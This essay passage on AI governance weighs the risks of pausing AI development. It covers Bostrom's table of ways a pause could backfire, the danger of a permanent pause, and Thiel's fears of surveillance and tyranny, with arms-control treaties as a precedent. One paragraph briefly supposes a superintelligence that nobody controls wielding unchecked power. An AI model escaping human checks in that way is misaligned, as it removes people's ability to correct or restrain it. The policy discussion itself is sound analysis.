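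### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. They fall into six kinds.

| Kind | What could go wrong | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bad timing | A pause comes too early and people refuse another; or governments ignore the warnings, nothing happens, and nobody listens next time | Tie the pause to what AI systems can do, not to a predicted date |
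| Bad rules | Companies tick boxes, useful products arrive late, and the danger remains | A limit on computation is easier to check than a safety plan |
| Work moves elsewhere | Reckless developers, secret programmes or exempt armies carry on; governments race harder, cheat or accuse one another of cheating | Include armies and inspect everyone |
| Harm during the pause | The economy shrinks and politics turns nastier; existing dangers last longer; chips and methods improve, so AI leaps ahead afterwards | Keep today's AI in use, and raise the limits in small steps |
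| Backlash | Some campaigners turn violent; companies unite to play down the risk and push safety researchers aside | Condemn violence and keep support broad |
| No way back | The machinery of enforcement becomes totalitarian, or a short pause becomes a permanent ban | Give inspectors narrow powers that end unless legislatures renew them |

The leap after a pause could be very large. If methods kept improving at the rate Epoch estimates during a five-year pause, the same chips would be about 180 times as effective for training when it ended. Raising the limits gradually would help developers learn from each step, but only if every country followed the schedule.

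A pause that never ends is also a realistic danger. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not today". This could happen even if everyone reasoned well, because if healthy people who are not very old always make the decision, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. Competition would usually prevent this, so Bostrom worries most about a single authority with no competitors. Regular votes would force people to reconsider, but they might keep voting to wait, which someone who favours permanent renunciation wouldn't count as a failure.

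The replies about cheating and about tyranny conflict. A loose international ban leaves development to the countries least willing to cooperate, but a tight one is harder to end and gives its enforcers more power. Bostrom thinks a smaller agreement might avoid some of these problems. If America and China were equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, both could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle. That would delay development by months or perhaps a few years, which is enough for someone who wants to pace it but probably not for Yudkowsky.

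Bostrom's list is a good guide to designing a pause but a weak argument against one, because anyone could write an equally long list of ways a race could go wrong. He mentions some possible benefits himself, such as more money for safety research even if the campaign for a pause failed.

### Tyranny without a halt

People who oppose enforcement for fear of tyranny also have to ask what would happen without it. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people, and they still missed a great deal. AI could read every message and listen to every call for a fraction of the cost. Bostrom's freedom tags and Thiel's government that monitors every keystroke would both depend on AI surveillance.

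Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The fourth step of Thiel's argument, that nobody could check or escape such a power, applies just as well to a company or government that controlled the only superintelligence, or to the superintelligence itself if nobody controlled it.

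Thiel could reply that competition would produce many superintelligences, each checking the others. That might happen, but AI has begun to speed up AI research, so a lead of a few months could grow into one that nobody can close. Rivals might act before they know whether it will. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage any project that seems about to give one country dominance. States would then be using coercion anyway, without agreed rules or inspectors.

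Thiel also worries about who wins the AI race. *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* (Faggioli, 2026) reports that in July Thiel accused Pope Leo XIV of indirectly working for the Chinese Communists, because regulation would slow American AI. Thiel assumes here that AI will give great power to whoever leads. If so, people who distrust concentrated power should fear an American winner as well as a Chinese one, particularly since Thiel sees the United States as a possible Antichrist.

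A permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so supporters of a halt can't ignore the risk of creating one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race carries a 10% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, while an enforced halt carries a 2% chance of extinction. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the halt is better as long as its chance of leading to permanent tyranny is below 13%. Someone who thinks a halt would almost certainly lead to tyranny should reject it, but the enforcement Aguirre proposes gives little reason to think so.

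The risk of tyranny also depends on who does the enforcing. Thiel imagines one authority with nobody outside it, whereas a treaty between rivals would leave each free to monitor the other and to withdraw. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a class of missiles and let each other verify it. For 13 years, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and inspectors from Moscow did the same at one in Magna, Utah.
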